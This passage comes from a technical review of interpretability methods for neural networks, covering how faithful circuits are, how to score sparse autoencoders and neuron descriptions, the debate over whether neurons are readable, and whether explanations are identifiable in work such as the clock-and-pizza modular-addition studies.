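Here m is the lead of the right answer over an alternative, N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. Averaging f over the circuit sizes gives higher scores to circuits that raise the right answer's lead, so leaving out components that oppose the right answer improves the score, and f = 1.3 counts as better than f = 1. The average distance between f and 1 is a better measure of a full explanation because it treats any departure from the model's behaviour, including f = 1.3, as an error.

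On the distance measure, where 0 is best, randomly chosen connections scored about 0.7. The best method overall was a refined version of the derivative-based shortcut for activation patching. On the indirect-object task, it scored 0.03 in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B, but on the harder of two sets of school science questions, it scored 0.22 in Llama.

Patching every connection one at a time was not always better than the shortcut that approximates it. It scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Mueller and colleagues note that it is so slow they ran it on fewer examples. It also measures each connection separately, so it can miss the effect of removing several at once, as with P and Q in the toy case.

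A good score shows that a circuit behaves like the model on a particular contrast between two answers, but getting one doesn't require explaining what any component does. Only one test checked whether the methods had found the right connections. It used a model that the researchers had trained to contain a known circuit, and the best method scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

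The variable track uses interchange interventions. This table gives the percentage of interventions in which Llama 3.1 8B gave the predicted answer, averaged across layers.

| Variable | Learned directions | Selected neurons | Selected SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Country of a named city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
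| Language of a named city | 63 | 58 | 55 | 47 |
| Carried digit in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

"Neurons" here means the individual entries of any activation. The learned directions come from distributed alignment search, which is trained to maximise this score, so its lead isn't surprising. More importantly, SAE features did no better than plain neurons, even though researchers train SAEs to find better units than neurons. The activations evidently contain information about known variables, but the SAEs did not divide it up in a way that helped with these tasks. SAEs may still help researchers find variables that nobody has thought of, which this track doesn't test.

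The low scores for the carried digit don't show whether the methods failed to find it or the model doesn't use one. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports later entries that beat these baselines. Combining several methods' rankings worked well for finding circuits, and nonlinear features worked well for locating variables. Nonlinear methods need some caution because, like a powerful probe, they may learn to do part of the computation themselves.

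### Networks trained to have small circuits

All of these tests would be easier if networks were less tangled. In November 2025 Gao and five colleagues at OpenAI reported training transformers with this aim. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero.

The models were trained on Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an automatic search removed as many nodes as it could while keeping the loss at 0.15, a probability of about 86% for the right answer. A node was a single neuron or a single entry in one of the lists that an attention head or layer reads or writes, much smaller than the whole heads that Wang and colleagues studied. The researchers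 fixed each removed node at its average over all the training data. This is a harder test than using an average over similar sentences, which preserves whatever those sentences share.

The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary dense model with the same overall performance. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP computes two values for each token. The first indicates whether the token contains an opening quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

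In the reverse experiment, the researchers removed only the circuit, and performance collapsed. If the model had contained a full backup, it would have kept working. This experiment is the completeness test with K equal to the whole circuit, the same test that exposed the missing part Q in the toy case.

Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close the list wrongly. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence that the circuit explains the behaviour than any of the ablation scores, because nobody had selected the circuit for predicting this mistake.

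However, the researchers fully worked through only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Circuits for harder tasks were less tidy. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### The objection that these are different models

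Gao compares these circuits favourably with the indirect-object circuit, which needed more than two dozen whole attention heads for a task of roughly similar difficulty. But Wang and colleagues explained a model that already existed, while Gao's team built new ones that were easier to explain. He concedes in a footnote to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that this makes the comparison harder, and guesses that the technique will extend to existing models.

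Some evidence supports that guess. The team trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one. A second example, about colons and line breaks, worked less well. In both examples, the team picked the nodes by hand and used a dense model with only four layers.

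*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This confirms that sparse models are easier to understand and that the dense models people actually use remain hard to understand. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead extracts circuits from existing dense models, without training a new one.

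A more basic objection is that the circuits may not be faithful even to the sparse models. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026), Jacob Drori trained his own sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. He then searched for a circuit that could do a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "when" if it was about a girl and "is" if it was about a boy. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. A sensible version of the task, with "she" and "he", needed about 10 nodes. The model had presumably never learned the nonsense rule, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that served other purposes.

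Drori also found nodes that had a different function in the circuit than in the full model. In one test, the right pronoun depended on the first of two names, but the search used only sentences in which the two people were opposite sexes. Many of the circuits it found simply gave the pronoun for the opposite of the second person's sex. They failed completely when both people were the same sex, although the full model was right 81% of the time.

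Much of this may be due to zero ablation, which Drori used because it gave smaller circuits. He thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, but it would have required about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. His results therefore don't refute the OpenAI circuits, which also passed the reverse test, but they do show that a search for the smallest circuit that performs a task can produce one the model doesn't use. A commenter on his essay suggests a stricter search, in which an adversary chooses which of the discarded nodes to ablate. A circuit that works only when all the discarded nodes are ablated would then fail.

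### A score of zero

Gao's statement that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures is hard to check, because he doesn't name the measures or give the results. He does say he would like circuits to pass a test like causal scrubbing or a successor to it. If he meant causal scrubbing's percentages, the statement would be wrong, since Redwood's explanations recovered 72% to 88% of the loss in very small models.

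The claim makes more sense if explanations simply pass or fail. His team acknowledges in its paper that its circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, which requires nodes with supposedly the same meaning to be interchangeable. For many tasks they weren't. In early experiments, it was also much harder to replace irrelevant nodes with randomly chosen values they actually take than with their averages. If an explanation must survive every permitted swap without loss, no published explanation of a language model's behaviour is known to pass.

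The share of a model's loss that an explanation recovers depends on which baseline counts as zero. Redwood uses random answers, which is generous because even a crude explanation does better than that. If the baseline were the performance of a much simpler model, an explanation that recovered 80% of the loss on Redwood's scale could score zero or less.

A test that everything fails can't show whether one method is better than another, so Gao recommends making the tests stricter in stages. He sees the main obstacle as social, because a result on a stricter test looks no more impressive than an older result on an easy one. Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing, similarly says its use has been limited because it makes people's explanations look bad, though he thinks the explanations really are bad. He believes nobody has ever produced a very faithful explanation of anything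 in a model larger than a toy, and that nobody will. Redwood gave up interpretability research a few months after publishing the method.

Low scores so far are compatible with both views. Drori proposes an experiment that would help: find a good measure of faithfulness, change the search to look for circuits that score well on it, and see whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones.

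## How much of a network the descriptions cover

A circuit accounts for one behaviour on a narrow set of prompts. To judge how much of a whole network they can explain, researchers need to measure coverage, which is the share of the network's parts, or of its performance, that the available descriptions account for. These two measures can give very different percentages even for a single tool, such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers have scored in many ways.

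### Five percentages for one autoencoder

Researchers report an SAE's sparsity as L0, the average number of dictionary items in use per token. A lower L0 leaves fewer items to interpret for each token, but their sum usually matches the activation less closely. Researchers therefore plot reconstruction error against L0 and consider an SAE better if its error is lower at the same L0.

The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for their translated activations. It gives all variance equal weight, although the network may depend heavily on a small part of it. Suppose an activation has two independent parts. One follows the topic of the text and has a variance of 99, while the other records whether the sentence contains "not" and has a variance of 1. An SAE that captures the first part perfectly and misses the second explains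 99% of the variance, but a model running on its output would treat a sentence and its negation alike.

Another score measures performance directly. Researchers run the model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation, record the loss on next-token prediction, and calculate

loss recovered = (ablated loss − SAE loss) ÷ (ablated loss − original loss).

Researchers usually measure the ablated loss by setting the activation to zero. Zeroing the running list in the middle of a model destroys nearly everything the model has computed, so even a poor SAE looks good by comparison. Leo Gao, replying to a post by Bushnaq, said this baseline "gives misleadingly big numbers". Both prefer to ask how much training computation a model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the SAE in place.

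In an invented example, an SAE has a million dictionary items, and an automated system has described 900,000 of them. The SAE explains 80% of the activation's variance. The model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the SAE inserted and 10.0 with the activation set to zero. A much simpler model has a loss of 2.5. In this family of models, lowering the loss by 0.2 takes ten times as much training computation.

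| What the percentage counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary items with a description | 900,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 90% |
| Variance reconstructed | given | 80% |
| Loss recovered, compared with a zeroed activation | (10.0 − 2.2) ÷ (10.0 − 2.0) | 97.5% |
| Loss recovered, compared with the simpler model | (2.5 − 2.2) ÷ (2.5 − 2.0) | 60% |
| Training computation that would give the same loss | one tenth of the original | 10% |

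The bottom row is not exaggerated. Bushnaq estimated in 2024 that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. This estimate was for an SAE at a single layer, and tracing a circuit requires SAEs at several layers. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same on a linear scale as one from 4.5 to 5.0, but he points out that it is much worse, because improvements become harder to get as a model gets better.

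The conversion to computation is rough because it depends on a curve that is hard to estimate. It also counts any damage from unnatural activations against the SAE. But it is harder to inflate than the other scores, and it comes closest to measuring whether the abilities that distinguish a strong model from a weak one remain after the replacement.

### Scoring the descriptions

The 90% in the table comes from counting descriptions without checking whether they are accurate. Researchers usually check descriptions automatically, with two language models. One reads passages on which an item is strongly active and writes a description. The other uses only that description to pick out the passages that activate the item (detection) or to estimate its activation on every token (simulation). The researchers then compare these predictions with the real activations.

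A description's score depends on the passages used in the test. Suppose an item described as "capital cities" is strongly active on Paris and Rome, weakly active on Lyon and inactive on Ouagadougou. A test that used only the strongest activations and random text would give the description a nearly perfect score. Adding Lyon would show that the item can be active on cities that aren't capitals, and adding Ouagadougou would show that it can be inactive on a capital. Gao wants descriptions that are both necessary and sufficient for an item's activity, which would rule out both errors.

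### The remainder, and DeepMind's negative results

Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct has no description. At least some of this remainder matters, because the model performs worse without it. Claflin, in *Feature Integration Spaces*, argues that even SAEs with high reconstruction scores leave polysemantic features and cause errors in the model's behaviour. He hypothesises that this happens because networks also encode how features combine, which a simple sum of features misses.

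Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs with lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity. It later concluded that it had made tactical errors by relying on this score. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, but nobody knew how useful a somewhat smaller error was.

The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary probe, because readable features should depend less on accidents of the training data. This prediction was mostly wrong. Results were also poor on unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. In 2025 the team moved away from SAEs as a central project, though it still found them useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

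These results don't show that SAE features are meaningless, because an ordinary probe trains on labelled examples of the exact task and can use all the information in an activation, including whatever the SAE loses. But anyone who treated the reconstruction score as a measure of understanding would have expected the SAEs to do better.

### Splitting the weights instead

A more basic problem with SAEs is that activations reflect the structure of the text as well as that of the network, so a dictionary can compress them well using units that the network never uses. The network may also use overlapping units. It might represent an elephant as a sum of "large", "grey" and "animal", with some later weights responding to the separate attributes and others to the combination. A sparse dictionary tends to represent the activation with either one "elephant" unit or three attribute units, and either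 choice misrepresents some of the later computation.

Parameter decomposition splits the weights rather than the activations. In a common form, it writes each table of weights W as a sum of simple pieces,

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of one pattern, v, is in its input and adds that amount of another pattern, u, to the output. A table can be split in infinitely many ways, so training searches for a split in which each input needs only a few pieces. A small helper network estimates which pieces an input needs. Training then weakens or removes the pieces judged unnecessary, in random combinations, and penalises any change in the model's output.

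The table with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of one piece with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and another with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For the input (1, 1), the first piece produces the full output, (4, 4), and the second produces zero. For the input (1, −1), the first piece produces zero and the second produces the full output, (2, −2). Someone explaining what the table does to one of these inputs can ignore the piece that produces zero.

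The pieces add up to the original weights, so this method leaves no reconstruction error in the activations. Its coverage depends on whether the pieces marked as unnecessary are unnecessary on all inputs, and on whether anyone can explain what the remaining pieces do.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, cites a result from this approach as evidence against superposition in MLPs. VPD, a version published by the interpretability startup Goodfire, found fewer live pieces in the MLPs than the MLPs have neurons. If MLPs computed many more functions than they have neurons, one would expect VPD to find more pieces. Linsefors still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors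 would probably outweigh the benefit. The low count is suggestive, but a method that wrongly merged several functions into one piece would also produce it.

### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

If MLPs don't have superposition, researchers may not need a dictionary to read them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long, informal essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that a network's own neurons are its readable building blocks. Cammarata, who helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition, presents this as a working hypothesis.

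In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure for this. A well-known neuron in the same network responded to both cats and cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that he now attributes this to a V shape that cats and cars share.

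Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable, which he blames on faults in the architecture and weak research tools. He retrained the network with ordinary design improvements from later years, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had a neuron for each kind. If networks combined unrelated concepts when they ran out of neurons, the smallest versions should have done so most. The result is his best evidence against superposition in image models, although it depends on his judgement of which concepts are related.

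To apply the idea to language models, he has to treat the two signs of a neuron's activation separately. A neuron in many current models multiplies two numbers,

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),

where x is the running list, g and u are the neuron's weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector, w, to the running list. If the activation is negative, it adds a multiple of −w, which can mean something quite different. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles.

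In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These percentages count every pole equally, regardless of how much the model depends on it.

The figures also depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this growth recursive generalisation and counts the result as one job with offshoots, but a stricter judge might count two. Weak activations also matter, because a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that the threshold changes the number, and says he included a number mainly because early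 reviewers wanted at least a rough figure.

Much lower estimates from 2023 are hard to compare with his. Anthropic researchers scored the median neuron in a small one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and researchers on an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since, so the difference between 1.7% and 90% doesn't show the effect of any one change.

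His claim about the cause of polysemanticity is also separate from his claim that neurons are readable. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes several ways a neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition, so superposition could be the wrong explanation even if many neurons were hard to read.

### Goodfire's measurements

Goodfire published a more systematic study in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

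They first tested how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they kept the most strongly activated neurons in the chosen experts, set the other 92.2% to zero, and found that the loss rose by 2.9%. This measures sparsity and doesn't depend on whether anyone can interpret the neurons. The increase is modest but may not be trivial. In the invented family of models above, a 2.9% increase on a loss of 2.0 is 0.058, about as much as the loss would rise if the training computation were halved.

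To find out what each neuron does, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output in many contexts. They then grouped these small circuits into modes, each a distinct function. Most neurons had either one mode or one that was overwhelmingly more important than the rest. These circuits are better evidence of what a neuron does than a list of the texts on which it is active, because two texts that look unrelated may involve the same computation. But a large minority of neurons could still have several important modes, and the result gives little weight to modes with small effects.

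The third set of tests evaluated the descriptions that AI agents wrote after experimenting on the neurons. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, since a passage about Colorado, for example, looks nothing like most random text. The same accuracy would also be less useful for searching ordinary text, where a neuron may fire rarely. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so only about 2% of its flags would be right.

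The simulation test is harder. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, then replaced its activations with ones that a model had predicted from the description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. If at most 80% of the damage could be repaired, for example, the simulation would have repaired about 58% of the total. The test also simulated only one neuron at a time. If simulated values replaced every neuron at once, the errors could build up from layer to layer.

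They also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This is impressive because the text was new. It shows that a description captured something that activates the neuron, though it may miss other things that do.

### What neurons add to the output

Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported similar conclusions from a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. They read each neuron's output vector with the J-lens, then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

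One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. It looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but it adds "John" in both cases. Across their samples, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. This percentage counts occasions on which neurons fired, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to a single topic.

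They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts are spread across many neurons, and it usually takes changes to many of them to make the model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact, so a person can still interpret its pieces.

Errors in the J-lens carry over to these results. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens averages derivatives over many positions in text, some of which are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version, which discards most of the noise, finds the model's intermediate steps more reliably.

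A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested neurons on the kind of practical task where SAEs had disappointed DeepMind. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Matching a trained method is a good result because neurons need no extra training or labelled examples.

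### The number of neurons still grows

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each model, inneratom-ai looked for the smallest share of neurons that kept the rise in loss within 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in the other families too, about sixfold in Qwen3 and 1.4-fold in Granite. Larger models therefore look cleaner by percentage, even though someone would have more to read. Even if every neuron had a perfect ten-word description, the descriptions for a single token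 in the largest Gemma 3 model would run to nearly three million words.

Answering a narrow question requires much less reading. Arora and colleagues needed only on the order of a hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement. The larger figure is for preserving nearly all of a model's predictions, which is closer to what full understanding would require.

inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in Goodfire's own model. The original figure of 7.8% kept leaves out the shared expert, an MLP that processes every token and that Goodfire left untouched. Counting it brings the share to 18%, or 12% if all the neurons compete in one ranking. The model is sparse by any of these counts, but the differences are large for a result whose headline is a percentage.

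The experts may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons were unusually selective on the tokens that the router sent them. But they looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, so much of the selectivity in those models came from the sorting. It is unknown whether this holds for Goodfire's model, because its router depends much less on which token it receives.

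Older evidence from image models also favours combinations of neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable. Cammarata could blame AlexNet's old design, as he does for the mess in InceptionV1, but his repairs might not work on AlexNet.

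### Readable parts and complex behaviour

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work described in Cammarata's essay. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

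*Media Monitor* also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood. This figure isn't comparable with Cammarata's 90%, which is the share of poles with a recognisable main job. Hilton's estimate covers the whole model, and his organisation looks for formal explanations from which an algorithm could deduce behaviour, a far stricter standard. His figure is best read as a judgement that almost everything remains to be explained, since there is no accepted unit for measuring "inner workings" to a hundredth of a percent.

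The objection behind his estimate is a good one. Every transistor in the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied simply acts as a switch, so on a measure like Cammarata's, the chip would score 100% before anyone knew how it fetched an instruction or added two numbers. The comparison somewhat understates the value of neuron descriptions, because learning that a neuron responds to Colorado tells us much more about a model's reasoning than learning that a transistor acts as a switch tells us about a video game. Goodfire's method also examines some of the connections between neurons. Still, a list of 286,000 accurate descriptions would not explain how the model compares two arguments or comes to abandon a plan. Cammarata says that the good news is not a full solution, and that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

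The choice of test material also limits what the percentages show. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and proposes harder ones, including gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt itself. The essay suggests checking whether a researcher learns more from an explanation than from reading the prompt. An explanation of a neuron that responds to Colorado in a passage about Denver may add very little. A jailbreak would be a better test because its text often doesn't reveal why it works, but jailbreaks are too rare in ordinary text to affect an average much.

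## When several explanations fit the same network

An explanation can cover a whole network and pass every test while a rival explanation passes the same tests. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply this idea to interpretability. An explanation of a network N is identifiable under a test T if

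the number of explanations of N that pass T = 1.

Identifiability therefore depends on the test as well as the network. A stricter test may eliminate rivals that a weaker one lets through.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could list and check every candidate explanation. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

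Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds. Their outputs always agree, but their steps differ. On the input (1, 1), both checks succeed in the first algorithm and both fail in the second.

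The researchers tried the field's two usual strategies. In the first, they looked for circuits that reproduce the network's behaviour, then interpreted the neurons as logic gates. They found 85 perfect circuits in one XOR network, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in all. In the second, they started with two candidate algorithms, looked for neurons that could store the intermediate results, and tested them with interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so by these standards the network computes XOR in two different ways at once.

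Larger networks had even more explanations. Choosing the smallest explanation rarely narrowed them to one, because fewer than 2% of the networks had a single minimal match between an algorithm and the neurons. None had only one interpretation of its circuits.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so a test has few chances to eliminate a wrong explanation, and the exact counts are a poor guide to large models. But the researchers also found 3,209 circuits in a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so the problem isn't limited to XOR. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reports a related problem in language models, where steering directions at right angles to each other can have nearly the same effect on behaviour.

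### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. Neel Nanda and colleagues found what appeared to be an algorithm that works like a clock in a small transformer trained on this task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) then described a second algorithm that gives the same answers.

Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the position of 1. The network stores each number as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, so adding angles x and y requires identities such as

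cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

This involves multiplying information about one number by information about the other, which attention can do.

The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge, at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1. The midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 1, such as 8 and 5, lie on the same line through the centre. Some are on the opposite side, at 195 degrees, but doubling 195 gives 390, which is the same angle as 30. Each possible answer has its own line, and the regions closest to the lines look like slices of pizza. The network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, so it doesn't need to multiply the inputs.

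This method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 11 and 5, but the answers are 2 and 4. The networks in the study used the numbers 0 to 58, so no two were exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs gave a weak signal. The networks made up for this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of pairs, and three circles together gave it for 91.4%.

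The two algorithms also give the possible answers different scores. For a circle on which neighbouring numbers are an angle w apart, the scores for answer c are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Both are highest when c is the right answer. In the clock algorithm, the right answer always scores 1, but in the pizza algorithm its score depends on how far apart a and b are. To measure this, Zhong and colleagues calculated

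distance irrelevance = average spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same a − b ÷ its spread among all pairs.

"The Clock and the Pizza" also measures whether small changes to the two inputs affect the scores in the same way. The effects should match in the pizza algorithm, which uses only the sum of the two points, but generally not in the clock algorithm. The table compares a transformer whose attention was fixed to be uniform with an ordinary one, both of which were always right.

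| Measurement | Clock predicts | Pizza predicts | Uniform attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | High | Low | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity of the two inputs' effects | Below 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.33 |

When the researchers isolated single circles in the uniform-attention model, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the model's scores. The clock formula still explained 75%, which might have seemed like a good result if nobody had thought of the pizza formula.

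The evidence for the clock in the ordinary model was weaker. It showed mainly that the model didn't behave like a pizza, and the right answer's score unexpectedly varied with a + b. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined groups of neurons together in the published models. The inputs to the supposed clock's neurons formed the same filled disc as the pizza's, and both models' neurons were most active when a and b were close. The paper concludes that both models use the same algorithm and that the clock doesn't occur naturally.

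*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one algorithm in both, at a more abstract level. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, such as every fourth one, and only the right answer is in all the sets. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify a number below 12.

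The measurements in the table still show that the models differ somehow, so whether they share an algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description is. Comparing only two explanations was also risky, because evidence against the pizza counted as evidence for the clock until someone considered a third possibility. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles at all, so many networks fitted neither description.

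### Matching any algorithm to any network

Causal abstraction is the formal theory behind interchange interventions. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network. The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function φ that rewrites the activations h as a new list of numbers. They replace some entries of φ(h) with values from another input, then apply φ in reverse to get activations the network can use.

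The theory doesn't limit how complicated the map φ can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without a limit, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under fairly mild assumptions. These are mainly that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for each possible answer, every layer has some activations that would produce it. The map can then identify the input from the network's activations, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and set the activations to produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. A perfect match of this kind is therefore no evidence of how the network computes its answers.

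The researchers also found such maps in practice. They tested an algorithm that handles the indirect-object task by choosing between two names based on their order. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm achieved a perfect score on untrained language models with random weights. It also matched small trained models that had never learned the task.

There are three ways to make the test more informative:

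- Researchers can allow only linear maps, which look for a variable along directions in activation space. In a model with 410 million weights, linear maps scored well only after training had taught the model the task. This restriction makes sense if networks really store variables along directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) knew of no pretrained large language model with a causal variable stored in any other way, but that may reflect where people had looked.
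- They can report the complexity of the map alongside its score. A simple map with a good score is better evidence than a complex one with a perfect score, but nobody has a principled way to trade one against the other. The same problem arises with probes.
- They can test the map on unfamiliar material. The nonlinear maps worked on new sentences but failed when the names were also new.

A newer result shows that linear maps can also be misleading. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, made up a rule in which a man takes a singular verb and a woman takes a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model should follow this rule. The model they studied had one direction that separated men from women and another that controlled the verb. A linear map joined the two, so inserting the value from a sentence about a woman made a plural verb more likely.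 The model therefore appeared to follow the rule, even though the map had created the link between gender and verb.

The same thing happened with a more plausible explanation, the carried digit in addition. Rotations of the activations had failed to locate it in Llama 3.1 8B, but a slightly more flexible linear map seemed to succeed. When the researchers removed the two dimensions this map had found, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Self-repair could explain some of this resilience, but a second sign also suggested that the feature was spurious. If it were genuine, ordinary inputs would already lie in the region that produces their own answers. Instead, all the addition problems lay in a neutral region, and the swap pushed them into regions that added or subtracted ten. Sutter and colleagues also proved that even rotations can produce false matches, though under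 stricter conditions.

### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

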